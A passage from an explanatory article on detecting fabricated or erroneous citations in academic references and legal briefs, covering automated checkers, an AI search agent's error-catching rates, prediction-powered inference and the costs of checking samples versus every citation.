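False alarms would be a bigger problem in a typical paper, where far fewer references are bad. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 references were bad and RefChecker performed as it did in this test. It would catch about 97 of the 100 bad references and wrongly flag about 5,000 good ones.

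SourceVerify, which graded the references for Smith and colleagues, did better in the comparison with human judgements described earlier. It confirmed no fake references, and 96 of the 99 human ratings of references it could not verify were "not real". It marked another 66 as needing a human decision, so a person could have concentrated on about a fifth of the sample. Because the co-author has a stake in the service, an independent test would be welcome.

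Checking a legal citation takes more than looking up the case, because a real case may not say what a brief claims. In the test described earlier, GPT-5 looked for errors inserted into legal briefs. For that test, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson at Princeton built an agent, a program that lets a model search over several steps. They tried the agent with four other models, and the test also included the 300 model-written holdings they had checked in Westlaw. The table shows the share of each kind of error the agent caught.

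| Kind of error | With GPT-5 | With the other four models |
|---|---|---|
| Case doesn't exist | 100% | 58–97% |
| Name belongs to a different case | 97% | 53–94% |
| Altered quotation | 83% | 33–67% |
| Misdescribed content | 84% | 50–56% |
| Wrong page reference | 18% | 16–25% |

The agent reliably catches the first two kinds of error with GPT-5 because a database lookup can reveal them. Catching the others requires the text of the opinion, and the gaps in free databases described earlier also make page references harder to check.

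The 84 percent figure for misdescribed content may be too high. More than half of these errors came from the 300 model-written holdings, most of which were wrong. An agent could have caught all the errors in that group by flagging every holding.

When the agent used GPT-5, fewer than half of the passages it flagged contained an error. It took an average of 16.9 steps per excerpt, or about five per citation, and reached its limit of 30 steps on more than a third of the excerpts. At that rate, the longest brief the researchers collected, with more than 1,000 citations, would take about 5,000 steps.

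The agent is still useful for screening. It found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs. In a summary of the research, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson suggest that courts could run such a tool at or before filing, so that people without lawyers could correct their citations before a judge sees them.

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) proposes a sensible way to divide the work of checking university dissertations. Software checks that every reference exists and that its details match. A person reviews anything the software flags and spot-checks whether real sources support the claims attached to them. The error rates used to plan those spot-checks should cover only the errors that remain after the automated stage, which may follow a different pattern from invented sources.

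### Combining automated and human checks

An imperfect checker can also improve an estimate of the overall error rate. In prediction-powered inference, the checker grades every answer, people grade a random sample, and the sample shows how far off the checker is:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{checker's error rate for all answers} + \text{average of (human grade − checker's grade)}$$

The average covers only the answers that people graded, and a grade is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Suppose the checker marks 60 percent of the 10,000 answers wrong. In a random sample of 300, people find an error rate 8 percentage points lower than the checker's. The estimate is 60 − 8 = 52 percent. If the checker and the people agree on 90 percent of answers, this estimate is as precise as one from 800 human checks alone.

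A poor checker makes the estimate worse if it is given full weight. RefChecker disagreed with the human verdict on 37 of the 104 references in Badalova and Mayr's test. Giving full weight to a checker like that would raise the estimate's variance by about 12 percent compared with ignoring the checker. Giving it less than half that weight would instead cut the variance by about 20 percent. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) cites other research showing how much the method depends on the correlation between automated and human grades.

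This correction helps less when the checker's scores have already been used to form bands. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that, with ten bands, even the best possible straight-line correction reduced the squared error by only another 1 to 5 percent.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out what share of the answers people should grade if the checker grades all of them:

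$$\text{share} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of automated check}}{\text{cost of human check}} \times \frac{E}{V-E}}$$

E is the average squared difference between the two grades, which here equals how often they disagree, and V is the variance of the human grades. People should grade about 8 percent of the answers if V is 0.25, the checker disagrees with people 10 percent of the time, and an automated check costs a hundredth as much as a human one. As E approaches V, the formula stops applying, and people should grade every answer in the sample without the checker.

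The same study also derives a rule for checkers that are more reliable on some answers than others. Under this rule, people grade more of the answers on which the checker is likely to be wrong, and all of those above a certain level of uncertainty. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several automated checkers with different costs and accuracies. These rules are designed to make the estimate as precise as possible, so someone who wants to prevent harm might allocate human checks differently.

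### When is it cheaper to check everything?

Checking only a sample of answers makes little sense if a check costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose a human check costs $5 and always finds the error, and each answer serves one person. In the undetected-error example, an answer about an obscure source has a 67 percent chance of containing an error that nobody else will notice. Checking that answer is worthwhile if the error would cost more than about $7.50. The threshold is about $18 for middling sources and $250 for central ones. If an undetected error costs more than $250, as one in a court filing easily could, every answer is worth checking.

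Automated checks are much cheaper. According to LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), one legal tool cost $25 a month for up to 100 reports, or as little as 25 cents each. At that price, choosing which briefs to check could cost more than checking them all. The tool covers only court cases, so someone would still have to check citations to statutes and articles.

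Checking everything is also the better choice when errors are very rare. Badalova and Mayr describe an audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who used software to verify about 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones. At that rate, about one in 24,000, a sample of 300 would almost certainly have found none. Even this audit left out more than a fifth of the 125.6 million references in the collection, because it covered only those with a standard identifier. If obscure sources are less likely to have an identifier, the audit would have missed a larger share of them.

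The law sometimes dictates what must be checked. UNC Law Library reports that in May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. A lawyer there can use citation counts to decide which cases to read most carefully, but must still check every citation.
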